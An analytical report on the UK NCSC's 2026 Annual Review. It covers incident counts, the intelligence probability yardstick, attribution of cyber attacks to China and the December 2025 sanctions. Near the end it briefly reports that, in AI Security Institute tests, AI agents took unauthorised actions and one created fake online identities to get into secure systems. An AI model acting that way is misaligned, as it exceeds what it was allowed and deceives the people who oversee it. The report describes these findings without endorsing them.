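# China, Russia and cybercriminals as AI-enabled threats in the NCSC Annual Review 2026

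## What the review is and how to read its language

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is the British government body that advises organisations and the public on cyber security and helps to manage serious cyber attacks on the UK. It is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. On 3 November 2026 it published its Annual Review, *The State of the Cyber Nation*, which covers 1 September 2025 to 31 August 2026. The NCSC presents China, Russia and criminal groups as growing threats to the UK and expects all three to use artificial intelligence more.

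The review records incidents that NCSC staff dealt with, repeats accusations that governments have made against other governments, and predicts what attackers will be doing by 2028. Readers who want to know how far attackers already use AI need to keep these three apart. The NCSC's vocabulary helps a good deal, because it is more exact than it looks.

### The NCSC and its annual review

The NCSC dates from October 2016, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Cyber security agencies overhaul grading system for online attacks*. Much of its public work is advice, with separate guidance for households, small firms and large organisations. It also helps victims directly, but says it gives priority to incidents on networks of national significance that could affect wider UK interests. An analytical team, NCSC Assessment, writes judgements about the cyber threat for policymakers.

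The NCSC is part of GCHQ, which gives it access to secret intelligence that outsiders lack. It is also an arm of a government that wants British organisations to take security more seriously. When the review was launched, GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, called on every organisation in the UK to act now, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News as *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). This is no reason to doubt the NCSC's figures, but the review is partly an effort to persuade, and its emphasis is consistent with that aim.

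Jarnecki (2025), in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, a comment for the London defence think tank RUSI, called the previous edition a "snapshot" of the UK's cyber security posture. He added that the review is not a vehicle for announcing government policy, and shouldn't be. The 2026 edition comes fairly close to being one. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, picked out several government programmes in it: Project DROMOS, which tests advanced AI systems on the government's networks to find weaknesses; a £70 million centre that will look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy; and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents.

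The review opens with statements from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, from the Minister of State and from the director of GCHQ, followed by a chapter on the NCSC's vision for the future. The most relevant chapter for this report is the NCSC's *Understanding the threat* (2026). It looks back over a decade of cyber threats, since the review marks the NCSC's tenth year, and has a section on how AI is affecting the threat.

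The NCSC published a separate report alongside the review, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (the AI assessment). It is narrower in scope than the review but looks further ahead, covering current trends in AI-enabled attacks and projections to 2028.

### How the NCSC grades incidents

The review often refers to critical national infrastructure (CNI) and ransomware. CNI means the services the country depends on, such as energy, water, transport, health, food and finance. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals data so that the attacker can demand payment.

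The NCSC's Incident Management team also categorises incidents by their severity and potential impact on the UK, according to the NCSC's *Categorising UK cyber incidents* (2023). Outside the NCSC, only law enforcement teams such as those at the National Crime Agency have the authority to assign a category.

The scale has six steps; until 2018, as Banerjee (2018) reported, there were three. The top half matters for the review:

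- **Category 1, national cyber emergency.** The attack causes sustained disruption of essential services or affects national security, and leads to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. This is the NCSC's wording as CyberTalk (2018) reproduced it. Ministers or the Cabinet Office lead the response.
- **Category 2, highly significant incident.** The attack has a serious impact on government, people or the economy, in Jarnecki's summary.
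- **Category 3, significant incident.** The attack concerns a large organisation, local government or the delivery of essential services.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the 2025 review, "nationally significant" covers all three of these categories, while "highly significant" means Category 2. An incident therefore becomes nationally significant at Category 3, one step below highly significant, even though "nationally significant" sounds like the graver label. A serious attack on one large company can qualify as nationally significant.

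The categories are based on an incident's impact, regardless of who the attacker was or what tools they used, so the total of nationally significant incidents is not a count of state attacks, let alone of attacks that used AI. When the six-step scale was introduced, officials told the Jersey Evening Post that individual judgements would still play a part in the grading.

### The probability yardstick

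In ordinary English "likely" and "highly likely" are vague. British intelligence analysts give them fixed meanings, on a scale that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) maintains and that *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out:

| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
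| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The ranges have gaps between them, and no phrase stands for an even chance. Analysts use words because most intelligence judgements are not based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. "Highly likely" means that analysts weighed the evidence they had and judged the odds to be about 80 to 90%, not that anyone measured a rate.

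NCSC Assessment is part of PHIA, and under the *PHIA common analytical standards* analysts should express probabilities with the yardstick, so it seems fair to read the NCSC's phrases on this scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the review's section on AI, the NCSC writes that AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors" but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. On the yardstick, "unlikely" means a chance of roughly one in four to one in three that AI does change what attackers are after, though many readers will take it as a "no".

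The yardstick's distinctions are easily lost in headlines and news reports. The NCSC judges it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK infrastructure by 2028. ABC News reported that the UK "will likely face" AI attacks, which is a weaker claim on the yardstick, but its headline said "will face", which is stronger. The headline on the NCSC's own press release also has no hedge: "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years".

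PHIA also asks analysts for a confidence rating of high, moderate or low, which rarely reaches the public. The rating describes how sound and stable the basis for a probability estimate is. Analysts can call an event highly likely with low confidence, meaning that they expect it but new information could easily change their estimate. Martin's launch-day article and the ABC News story both give the NCSC's forecasts without a confidence rating.

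Outsiders can examine only some of the basis for these judgements. According to the NCSC's AI assessment, NCSC Assessment combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic material and open sources. Readers can look up the academic and open material, and security companies publish some of what they know. But readers cannot see the classified intelligence or tell how much a given judgement relies on it. The PHIA standards offer some reassurance about method, because they require analysts to separate judgements based on information from those based only on assumptions. Outside readers still have to take the judgements partly on trust, or test them against what companies, investigators and other governments have published.

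### Counts, attributions, descriptions and forecasts

The NCSC makes four kinds of statement in the review, and they need different kinds of support.

A **count** is a number from the NCSC's own caseload. For example, Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the NCSC rated 80 incidents in the year as nationally significant. Counts are the firmest material in the review because the NCSC handled the cases itself, but they cover only attacks it learned of, and the ratings depend on the raters' judgement.

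An **attribution** is a statement that a named state, agency or group carried out an attack. For example, the UK and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service, for a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid. An attribution concerns a past event, so it is either right or wrong, but the public seldom sees all the evidence, and the accused usually reject it. Moscow, Beijing and Tehran have repeatedly denied such accusations, according to a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, *Supermarket fridge attack is just the start, says UK cybersecurity chief* (2026). An attribution that names one unit of one agency makes a much stronger claim than one that says an attack had links to a state.

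A **description of an actor** is a general characterisation, as when the NCSC calls Russia the most audacious cyber threat today. No single incident would prove or disprove it. It shows how NCSC analysts rank the threats, which is useful given the information they have, but it is not evidence that Russia did any specific thing, with or without AI.

A **forecast** concerns the future and normally carries a yardstick phrase, such as "highly likely". The NCSC thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028. Even if correct, this forecast describes 2028 and is only indirect evidence about 2026.

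Sentences often mix these. At the launch Horne said that China "highly likely has the intent" and is best positioned to use AI against the UK's critical infrastructure. This is a description that includes a probability, "highly likely", which applies to China's intent. He did not say that China had used AI in this way, or how likely it was to do so.

In a lecture at RUSI, Horne said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting CNI and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, and that around 75% of them were "believed to be linked to state actors". Unlike the count of incidents, the 75% figure depends on attribution, which Horne stated only as a belief and without naming any state. The title of RUSI's write-up, *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026), presents that belief as fact and applies the percentage to attacks on UK infrastructure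 in general, not just the incidents the NCSC managed. The lecture figures also cover a different twelve months from the review's.

### Iran and the supermarket refrigeration attacks

Iran is less prominent in the review than China or Russia. Constantin reports the NCSC's view that Iran-linked groups show how cyber operations can cause indiscriminate disruption at scale. At the launch, Horne said more directly that Iran was carrying out malicious cyber operations around the world, including against the UK. According to ABC News, he also said it was targeting individuals whom the Iranian regime regards as a threat. Neither report ties these descriptions to a named incident. The NCSC's forecast about states and AI names China and Russia but includes Iran only as one of the "other nation states".

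Horne's most vivid example at the launch came from outside the review's period. On the night of Sunday 11 October 2026, attackers remotely triggered the defrost function on refrigeration units in French supermarkets, spoiling the fresh food inside. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026), citing the broadcaster BFMTV, reports that the attack hit about 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. BFMTV also reported that the attackers had targeted older software on controllers made by the Danish company Danfoss, which had not confirmed this when Martin wrote. *UK Tackles Fridge and Freezer Vulnerability After Wave of European Hacks* (2026), another Reuters story, published by Deccan Chronicle, reports that a further wave hit shops from Sweden to Belgium in early November, the week of the launch.

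Horne called the refrigeration attacks "just the foothills" and used them to show how easily hostile actors could exploit civilian infrastructure. They illustrate old, neglected technology well, but they are not part of the review's evidence, because the French attack came about six weeks after the period closed and the shops were in France. They also reveal little about AI. The Straits Times reported that NCSC officials thought the attackers probably did not need advanced AI, because the weaknesses were already known. Horne argued that AI will make old flaws like these easier to find and to exploit on a huge scale.

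## What the incident figures show

The NCSC rated 80 cyber incidents as nationally significant in the year to 31 August 2026, down 61% from 204 the year before. The fall is surprising because the review's main message is that the threat is growing. The reason for the fall is unclear.

### Four years of totals

Victims report attacks to the NCSC, whose incident team picks out the cases that need its support. Staff then grade the incidents, and those in the top three categories count as nationally significant. According to Constantin, the team received 1,831 reports in 2025–26, and 337 of them needed its support.

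The NCSC's Early Warning service also alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises of their networks. These alerts differ from the incident figures because some will have been false alarms and nobody graded them by the harm done.

Earlier reviews allow a longer comparison. The 2022–23 totals below come from The Record's *Cyber incident reports hit 'all-time high,' warns UK NCSC*, those for 2023–24 from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber-Attacks Surge as Threats Hit Harder, Warns NCSC*, and those for 2024–25 from Infosecurity Magazine's report on the 2025 review. The shares and weekly rates are calculated from these totals.

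| Review year | Reports | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant | Share of supported incidents | Per week | Highly significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 | 17% | 1.2 | 4 |
| 2023–24 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% | 1.7 | 12 |
| 2024–25 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% | 3.9 | 18 |
| 2025–26 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% | 1.5 | unclear |

From the previous year to the latest, reports rose by 6%, while incidents needing support fell by 21%. The share of those incidents that were nationally significant halved. When the 2025 review appeared, the law firm Pinsent Masons highlighted the 48% share, and Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week* led with the weekly rate. Both figures are now out of date, though they will probably still be cited for a while.

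The last column has a gap because Constantin's figures for 2025–26 don't include highly significant incidents, the second-highest grade. In 2024–25 these made up only 18 of the 204 nationally significant incidents, about 9%, so the total could drop to 80 without the worst attacks becoming rarer. A lower total also doesn't necessarily mean less damage, since one attack on a large manufacturer can cost more than dozens of smaller ones.

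Nationally significant incidents rose by about 130% in 2024–25, from 89 to 204, while highly significant incidents rose by 50%, from 12 to 18. Some coverage of the 2025 review mixed up the two grades. Expert Insights' *UK Sees A 50% YoY Increase In Significant Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025) put the rise in nationally significant incidents at 50%.

### Why the number fell

Over the four years, 2024–25 is the exception. The NCSC recorded more nationally significant incidents that year than in any year before it, and the 2025–26 figure is close to the one for 2023–24. The fall in 2025–26 may therefore be partly a return to a more ordinary level after an unusually bad year.

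A serious flaw in a widely used product can raise a year's incident count. Attackers who learn of the flaw can use it against many organisations within days, and each victim may become a separate incident. Expert Insights reported that at least 29 incidents in 2024–25 traced back to a few major software flaws. Even if all 29 were nationally significant, and nothing similar happened in 2025–26, they would explain less than a quarter of the drop of 124 incidents.

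On its own, a stricter line between Category 3 and Category 4, the highest grade that doesn't count as nationally significant, looks able to explain about a quarter of the fall. If the NCSC had changed nothing else, the 124 missing incidents would have appeared in the lower grades, but the number of supported incidents in those grades rose by only 32, from 225 to 257.

A higher bar could explain more if the NCSC had also become more selective about which cases to support, and the figures are consistent with that. The NCSC's staff supported 25% of reported cases in 2024–25 and 18% in 2025–26. At the earlier rate, they would have supported about 455 incidents in 2025–26 instead of 337. A higher bar at both stages would produce this pattern, but so would victims reporting slightly more attacks in a year when attacks were less severe. The totals alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

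Horne's remarks in April 2026 make the drop harder to understand. Seven months into the review year, he said that the rate of nationally significant incidents was steady at about four a week, and that most of them now came from states. At that rate, the NCSC would have passed 80 incidents in January and had about 120 by the start of April, but its total when the year ended in August was 80.

Both statements can be true only if they use different periods or different definitions. Horne may have quoted an average that included part of the previous review year, when the rate was about four. Or the NCSC may have regraded some incidents between April and the autumn, perhaps after learning that they had done less harm than staff first feared. The first explanation seems at least as likely, because speakers often reuse well-known figures. Either way, the fall from 204 to 80 is weak evidence that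 serious attacks on the UK became rarer. It also weakens any argument from the 2025 figures that such attacks had more than doubled, because the same measure has since fallen by at least as much as it rose.

### How many incidents come from states

Accounts of Horne's June 2026 RUSI lecture disagree about the period covered by his figures of more than 200 infrastructure incidents and a state-linked share of about 75%. RUSI gives it as the year to May 2026, while Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) puts the same 200 incidents between January and May. The shorter period would more than double the weekly average, from about four incidents to more than nine.

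The total almost certainly covers 12 months rather than five. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* also gives the period as the 12 months to May 2026. Computer Weekly applies the three-quarters share to "the past year", which fits badly with a five-month total. "The year to May" is easy to mishear as "this year, to May".

The review's totals also make it unlikely, though not impossible, that there were more than 200 infrastructure incidents between January and May 2026. Those months fall entirely within the review year, in which the NCSC supported 337 incidents of every kind. More than 200 infrastructure incidents in those five months would leave fewer than 137 for all other sectors in the same period and for every sector in the other seven months.

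Computer Weekly's headline also assigns all 200 attacks to hostile states. Three-quarters of just over 200 is roughly 150.

Many of the infrastructure incidents must have been fairly minor. The year to May 2026 includes three months of the previous review year, when the NCSC was recording about 17 nationally significant incidents a month. If the summer of 2025 was typical of that year, those three months had about 51. Adding all 80 from 2025–26 gives a maximum of about 131 for the lecture's twelve months. At least 70 or so of the roughly 200 infrastructure incidents were therefore not nationally significant, and the true number is probably higher because some of the 131 will have hit organisations outside infrastructure. An incident "affecting" infrastructure need not have interrupted anything, and the total presumably includes incidents at suppliers and intrusions that defenders caught early.

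Horne's April statement was about the most serious incidents in any sector, while his June statement was about incidents of any severity in one part of the economy. Taking 75% of the review's 80 incidents, or of its 337, would not give the number of state attacks on the UK.

It is also hard to say whether the states' share is rising. Horne's use of "now" in April implies that it is. But the NCSC's 2025 review, as Security on Screen reported it, attributed a substantial proportion of incidents to states and highly capable criminals combined, so there is no earlier percentage for states alone to compare with the 75%.

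The NCSC's own role probably raises the share. It gives priority to the networks that foreign intelligence services most want to enter, and it is better equipped than most to recognise those services at work. A fraud against a small builder may never reach its incident team. The 75% is therefore a much better guide to what the NCSC deals with on infrastructure networks than to cyber attacks in general.

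### How the attackers got in

Most successful attacks in 2025–26 used methods that security staff have known for years. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways, according to Constantin:

- **Exploiting public-facing applications.** The attacker uses a flaw in software that anyone on the internet can reach, such as a website or a customer portal.
- **Phishing.** A deceptive message persuades someone to give up a password or open a harmful file.
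- **Misuse of valid accounts.** The attacker logs in with real credentials, often stolen ones, and looks like an ordinary user.
- **Exploiting remote services.** The attacker comes in through the systems that let staff or suppliers connect from elsewhere.

The 88% figure applies only to large organisations and describes how an attack started. It doesn't measure how far the intruder got or what the attack cost. The methods also overlap. An employee who falls for a phishing message may reveal the password that the attacker later uses to log in, so someone has to decide which step counts as the start.

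According to Martin, the NCSC found that even state-linked attackers often got in through internet-facing applications, using flaws that the victim had not patched in time although a fix existed. States have good reason to save their sophisticated tools for better-protected targets. The method of entry is therefore poor evidence of who the attacker was, and prompt patching helps protect against both criminal gangs and foreign intelligence services.

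AI may already matter despite the 88%, because the figure is based on how attackers got in. If an attacker has a language model write a convincing email, the incident is still phishing. If an AI tool finds an unpatched server in minutes instead of days, the incident still begins with a public-facing application. Burrows (2026), in *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, reports the NCSC's view that attackers are more likely to use AI to improve and scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. If the NCSC is right, even heavy use of AI would leave the list of entry methods much the same. It would change the number of attacks, or how quickly attackers move after a flaw becomes public, and a breakdown by entry method doesn't measure either.

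### What the counts miss

The totals start from what victims choose to report to the NCSC. The Record described the 2,005 reports in 2022–23 as voluntary and noted that they were up 64% on the year before. Attacks may have increased that year, but victims may also have become more willing to report them. Companies may keep quiet out of embarrassment, on legal advice or to avoid worrying customers, and a small firm may not think of calling the NCSC.

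The 8,500 organisations that received Early Warning alerts outnumber the supported incidents by about 25 to one, which gives a rough idea of how much lies outside the caseload. Most of those organisations probably had a minor problem or a false alarm, but the NCSC's incident team can't have handled nearly that many cases. The NCSC's *7 things we learned* (2026) draws the review's lessons about the country's resilience from the 337 supported incidents. In those cases somebody noticed the attack, reported it and needed help, so they exclude organisations that stopped an attack themselves or never knew they had been attacked.

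Espionage is the hardest threat to count because successful spies leave their victims unaware, whereas ransomware gangs have to announce themselves to get paid. Intrusions may be months or years old when investigators find them, so an incident in the 2025–26 figures can reflect a break-in from well before September 2025. A low total may mean that spies did little that year or that they weren't caught. Ranking the threats by number of known incidents will also tend to understate the threat from the most careful state hackers relative to criminals, although the NCSC's access to secret intelligence must correct for some of this.

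The year's published totals do not include a count of incidents in which attackers used AI. Such a count would be difficult to make because a victim's records might show that a message arrived, that someone logged in and that files left the network, but would rarely show whether a person or a model wrote the message or chose the target. Investigators can sometimes tell, for instance when malicious software contacts an AI service while it runs, but most uses of AI happen earlier, on the attacker's own machines. Any published count would therefore be a minimum, and it could rise simply because investigators got better at detecting AI use.

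Incidents fell, but at the launch Horne warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months. His evidence was about flaws that defenders are finding. Martin quotes him as saying that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

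Finding more flaws could lead to more attacks, because attackers can learn from each published patch what to look for on machines without it. It could equally lead to fewer if organisations patch quickly. The review's totals are little evidence either way, since they stop at the end of August and the Linux patches came in October. If Horne is right, the rise should appear in the figures for 2026–27, provided the NCSC grades incidents the same way.

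## China: what the UK alleges and how Beijing answers

Horne's figures for state attacks combine all hostile states, so they don't show how many incidents came from China. Outsiders have to rely on the NCSC's descriptions of China and the UK's public accusations. The NCSC calls Chinese activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge facing the UK and, as Constantin reports, names China as the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure. The public accusations are more specific but much less about AI. When the UK sanctioned two Chinese companies in December 2025, it accused them of ordinary hacking and of helping others to hack.

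### From "sophisticated" to "peer competitor"

The NCSC's language about China has hardened over several years. In its 2023 review, the NCSC reported that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state were "deploying sophisticated capability" in ways that threatened UK interests. In December 2024, when Horne gave his first major speech as chief executive, the NCSC's *Risk facing UK "widely underestimated"* (2024) used the phrase "highly sophisticated and capable". The 2025 review kept that wording, and The Independent's *China and Russia posing 'significant threat' to UK* quotes the NCSC calling China a "highly sophisticated and capable threat actor" with targets in many sectors around the world.

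Horne went further six months later, in April 2026, when he told the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow that China's military and intelligence agencies showed an "eye-watering level of sophistication" and called China "a peer competitor in cyberspace" (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). In May, Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, described China as "a science and tech superpower" (Fortune, 2026).

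"Peer competitor" is a term from military strategy for a rival of roughly equal strength. Unlike the older phrases, it compares China's hackers with someone else, presumably the UK and its allies. SC Media's *China emerges as 'peer competitor in cyberspace,' UK NCSC head warns* (2026) called it a significant escalation from earlier descriptions. That seems right about the wording, but the phrase is weaker evidence that Chinese hackers improved much between October 2025 and April 2026. Horne chose it for a conference speech, where speakers need memorable lines, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced £90 million for cyber defence on the same stage.

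The 2026 review instead compares China with other cyber threats to the UK and ranks it first, which does not imply that China is the UK's equal. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm' Driven by Tech Advances* (2026) cites a Google analyst who thinks hostile states are hard to compare because they have different goals. The NCSC partly avoids this problem by using a different superlative for each state, calling China the most sophisticated and Russia the most audacious.

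"Sustained" is the part of the description that outside data can roughly test. Two days after the review came out, *Chinese Nation-State Threat Activity Falls Sharply in Q2 and Q3 2026* (Coker, 2026) reported that the security company Trellix had observed a 41.4% drop in China-linked activity between April and September, a period that overlaps the review year by five months. The drop fits badly with "sustained" but doesn't refute it. A security company mostly sees what its own products detect, wherever its customers are, whereas the NCSC is describing the threat to the UK. Detections also fall when hackers get better at hiding. Coker gives a change in Beijing's priorities as a possible reason for the drop, and such a change could leave operations against Britain unaffected. Still, anyone arguing that Chinese activity grew steadily through 2026 would need to explain Trellix's figure.

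### Capability, intent and use of AI

At the launch, Horne said that China "highly likely" has the intent to use AI against critical infrastructure and is best positioned to do so. He hedged only the claim about intent. The Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026), described China as "likely the best equipped", which makes its capability sound less certain than Horne did. The story's opening sentence omits the claim about intent.

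The claim about capability is only a ranking, so China could be ahead of Russia and Iran in using AI for hacking and still be some way from using it to shut down a power station. Horne's word "operations" covers stealing documents from an energy company and quietly getting into its network for later use, as well as causing a blackout. He didn't say that China intends to cause a blackout.

Some public evidence points to Chinese work on AI for hacking. Recorded Future News, which publishes The Record, reported earlier in 2026 on leaked Chinese technical documents that outline efforts to build AI systems that can move through defended networks undetected. If the documents are genuine, they show that someone in China wants such a system and has planned how to build it, but not that it works or that anyone has used it against a foreign target.

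The public evidence on intent is mostly about infrastructure rather than AI. In December 2024 the NCSC pointed to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American infrastructure. Estonia's cyber security agency, RIA, says in *Cyber menu 2025* that Chinese activity in 2025 extended to "pre-positioning in Western critical infrastructure", which means gaining access to systems in advance so as to be able to disrupt them in a crisis. A state doing this would want tools that make the work faster, and AI is one. The NCSC's judgement about intent is therefore plausible even without the secret intelligence behind it, although this reasoning infers an interest in using AI from an interest in gaining access. Estonia's agreement adds some support, but perhaps not much, since NATO allies share intelligence and may be relying on the same reports.

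For actual use of AI, the NCSC's most direct statement comes from the 2025 review. It said that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea "are using large language models", the kind of AI behind chatbots. According to The Independent, the NCSC listed these uses:

- avoiding detection
- researching targets
- sorting through stolen data
- tricking people into giving access
- looking for software flaws and ways to exploit them

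The NCSC wrote this in the present tense and without a probability phrase, so it was describing what it believed was already happening. But it grouped four countries together, so a reader can't tell which of them did what, how often, or whether AI affected the result. Most of the listed tasks are support work that people did before language models existed.

The 2026 review's claims about China and AI seem to have less public evidence behind them. Constantin, ABC News and The Straits Times all report the NCSC's statements about China without citing a Chinese incident, and the one case study Constantin describes is the Russian attack on Poland's grid. Anthropic reported the best-known example of Chinese espionage run through a commercial AI model, which was Anthropic's own.

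### The December 2025 sanctions

On 9 December 2025 the British government sanctioned two technology companies based in China. It sets out the allegations against each in *UK clamps down on China-based companies for reckless and irresponsible activity* (2025).

The UK government accused Sichuan Anxun Information Technology Co. Ltd, better known as i-Soon, of targeting more than 80 government and private IT systems worldwide and of supporting others who were planning malicious cyber activity.

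Integrity Technology Group Incorporated, or Integrity Tech, allegedly ran a covert network and gave technical help to others carrying out attacks, with targets that included UK public sector IT systems. The technology news site DIGIT, citing the Foreign Office's notice, reports that the network was a botnet of more than 260,000 devices worldwide. A botnet is a set of hijacked devices whose owners usually don't know that someone else is using them. Attackers like botnets because their traffic then seems to come from an ordinary home or office, often in the victim's own country. The Foreign Office claims that this botnet gave malicious actors unauthorised access to the data and systems of British public bodies.

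The summary at the top of the government's announcement gives the impression that both companies hacked Britain directly, but the details below it are weaker. According to the summary, both "carried out cyberattacks against the UK and its allies", and together they attacked the 80 systems. The details name only i-Soon as targeting those systems, and the government doesn't say that any of them was British. Integrity Tech is linked to British targets, but mainly as a company that helped other attackers.

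The announcement contains very little evidence. The government named no victims, gave no dates for the intrusions and didn't explain how investigators had traced them to the companies. The law didn't require it to. A British minister needs only reasonable grounds to suspect someone's involvement to sanction them, far less than the proof a criminal court would require. A separate notice from the UK government (2025) froze both companies' assets, so nobody in the UK may deal with their money or property. The embarrassment may matter more than the freeze to companies that do most of their business in China.

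The Integrity Tech allegation was also not new. The Independent reports that the NCSC and its allies had exposed the company's botnet in September 2024, about 15 months before the sanctions. The sanctions fall within the review year, but the company's alleged conduct goes back at least to 2024. The announcement does not make clear when i-Soon's alleged conduct took place. The sanctions are therefore decent evidence that the UK believes Chinese companies have been hacking British and allied targets for some time, but they show little about what Chinese hackers did in 2025–26.

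The government also did not mention AI in the announcement, which isn't surprising given that the botnet was running by September 2024. The sanctions are therefore not evidence for the NCSC's judgements about China and AI.

The government connected the sanctions with an accusation made just before the review year. In August 2025 the UK and 12 other countries issued a joint advisory about Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that they consider affiliated with the Chinese state. The advisory linked three more companies to some of the group's activity: Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong Information Technology and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie Network Technology. According to the UK government, the hackers targeted governments, telecommunications, transport and military infrastructure around the world so that Chinese intelligence could identify people and track their movements and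 communications. Again, the government's summary of the case doesn't mention AI.

### How contractors complicate attribution

All five companies are private, so tracing an attack to one of them doesn't settle whether the Chinese state was behind it. Suppose investigators find that someone broke into a British council's network through a hijacked router in Integrity Tech's botnet. They still need to know who was using the botnet that day, whether that person worked for an intelligence service, and whether the service had asked for the break-in. If several customers shared the botnet, the same router could turn up in otherwise unrelated attacks. A contractor might also break in somewhere on its own initiative and look for a buyer afterwards.

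The British government's wording allows for some of this uncertainty. It said that "some" of China's cyber companies provide services to Chinese intelligence. The NCSC judged that the whole network of private firms, data brokers and hackers for hire "almost certainly" supports state-linked operations. That judgement is about the industry, and an analyst could hold it while being much less sure who ordered a given attack. It also has some public support, since RIA writes that data leaks have revealed extensive cooperation between private companies and the state.

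People tend to be less careful than this when they talk about the cases. According to the government's notes, the August 2025 advisory links three companies to "some of the activities associated with" a state-affiliated group. When Horne launched the 2025 review that October, he made a considerably stronger claim, that the three companies had conducted a global campaign "on behalf of their host nation". The Independent used Flax Typhoon, Microsoft's label for a hacking group, as another name for Integrity Tech, a registered company. That treats the company as the group itself, which is a different claim from saying that it supplied the group.

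Using contractors gives China some deniability, because it can blame an exposed operation on criminals or on a firm that went too far. The UK has tried to weaken this excuse. In the sanctions announcement, the government complained of "unrestrained actors in China" and said their attacks went against cyber principles agreed at the UN, under which a state should not knowingly let others use its territory for such attacks. If the UK can show that Beijing knew what the companies were doing and let them carry on, it has grounds for complaint even without proof that an official gave the order. Knowingly allowing the attacks is easier to prove than ordering them, but it is a less serious charge, and the British government does not always make clear which of the two it is alleging.

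### Beijing's reply to the sanctions

China's Foreign Ministry responded the next day. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, accused the UK of "using cybersecurity issues for political manipulation" and said that China had lodged "stern representations" in Beijing and London, AFP reported (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). He also said that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law, according to *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026), which the Chinese state newspaper Global Times published after the 2026 review came out.

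Guo Jiakun objected to the UK's motives. In the remarks these outlets carried, he didn't dispute any particular allegation, such as the existence of the botnet or Integrity Tech's control of it. A flat denial wouldn't have told outsiders much either, because governments normally deny spying whether or not they did it.

There is some basis for calling the sanctions political. Ministers chose the date, long after the NCSC had exposed the botnet. They announced the measures together with sanctions on Russian media and ideas outlets. SecurityWeek reported that Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper was warning Western countries about information warfare the same day. Relations with China were also being debated in British politics that autumn. The Independent reported in October that a spying case had recently collapsed and that a decision was due on Beijing's plan for a very large embassy in London.

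But politics explains the timing better than it explains the allegations, since a government can have political reasons for publicising an attack that really happened. The UK and its allies had already made the core claim about Integrity Tech in 2024, when none of this was in the news. The announcement would also be an odd way to stir up hostility. The government called China a fellow permanent member of the UN Security Council, credited it with almost a third of global growth over the past decade and said that it wanted cooperation.

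### Xiao Xinguang on Western AI weapons

The Global Times article, published on the day of the review, gives a more substantial reply. Guo and Li interviewed Xiao Xinguang, chief software architect at the Chinese security company Antiy. Xiao argued that Western countries, not China, have "spared no effort" in turning advanced AI into a weapon. He said the UK's real aim is to keep the West free to launch AI attacks while denying its targets the right to build a deterrent. He also found it incoherent for Western institutions to discover AI's hacking capabilities and then accuse China of wanting to use them.

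Guo and Li cite two news reports in his support. The Financial Times reported in June 2026 that Anthropic engineers were working inside the US National Security Agency (NSA) to help it deploy the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. It was unclear whether the engineers were assisting live operations, but one person close to the matter said Mythos would be useful for getting into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. In August, Reuters reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. One agent created fake online identities to get into secure systems.

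The NSA report is stronger support for Xiao. If it is accurate, the United States is doing more or less what the NCSC says China intends to do. There is also independent reason to think an American company was ahead in the technology. The AI Security Institute found an earlier version of Mythos more capable at cyber offence than any model it had evaluated before, according to The Record, although the institute's test systems were easier to break into than well-defended real ones. These tests are poor evidence for Xiao, however, because a government body that tests models for dangerous behaviour and reveals what it finds isn't turning them into weapons. Finding that a tool is dangerous is also consistent with worrying about who else might use it.

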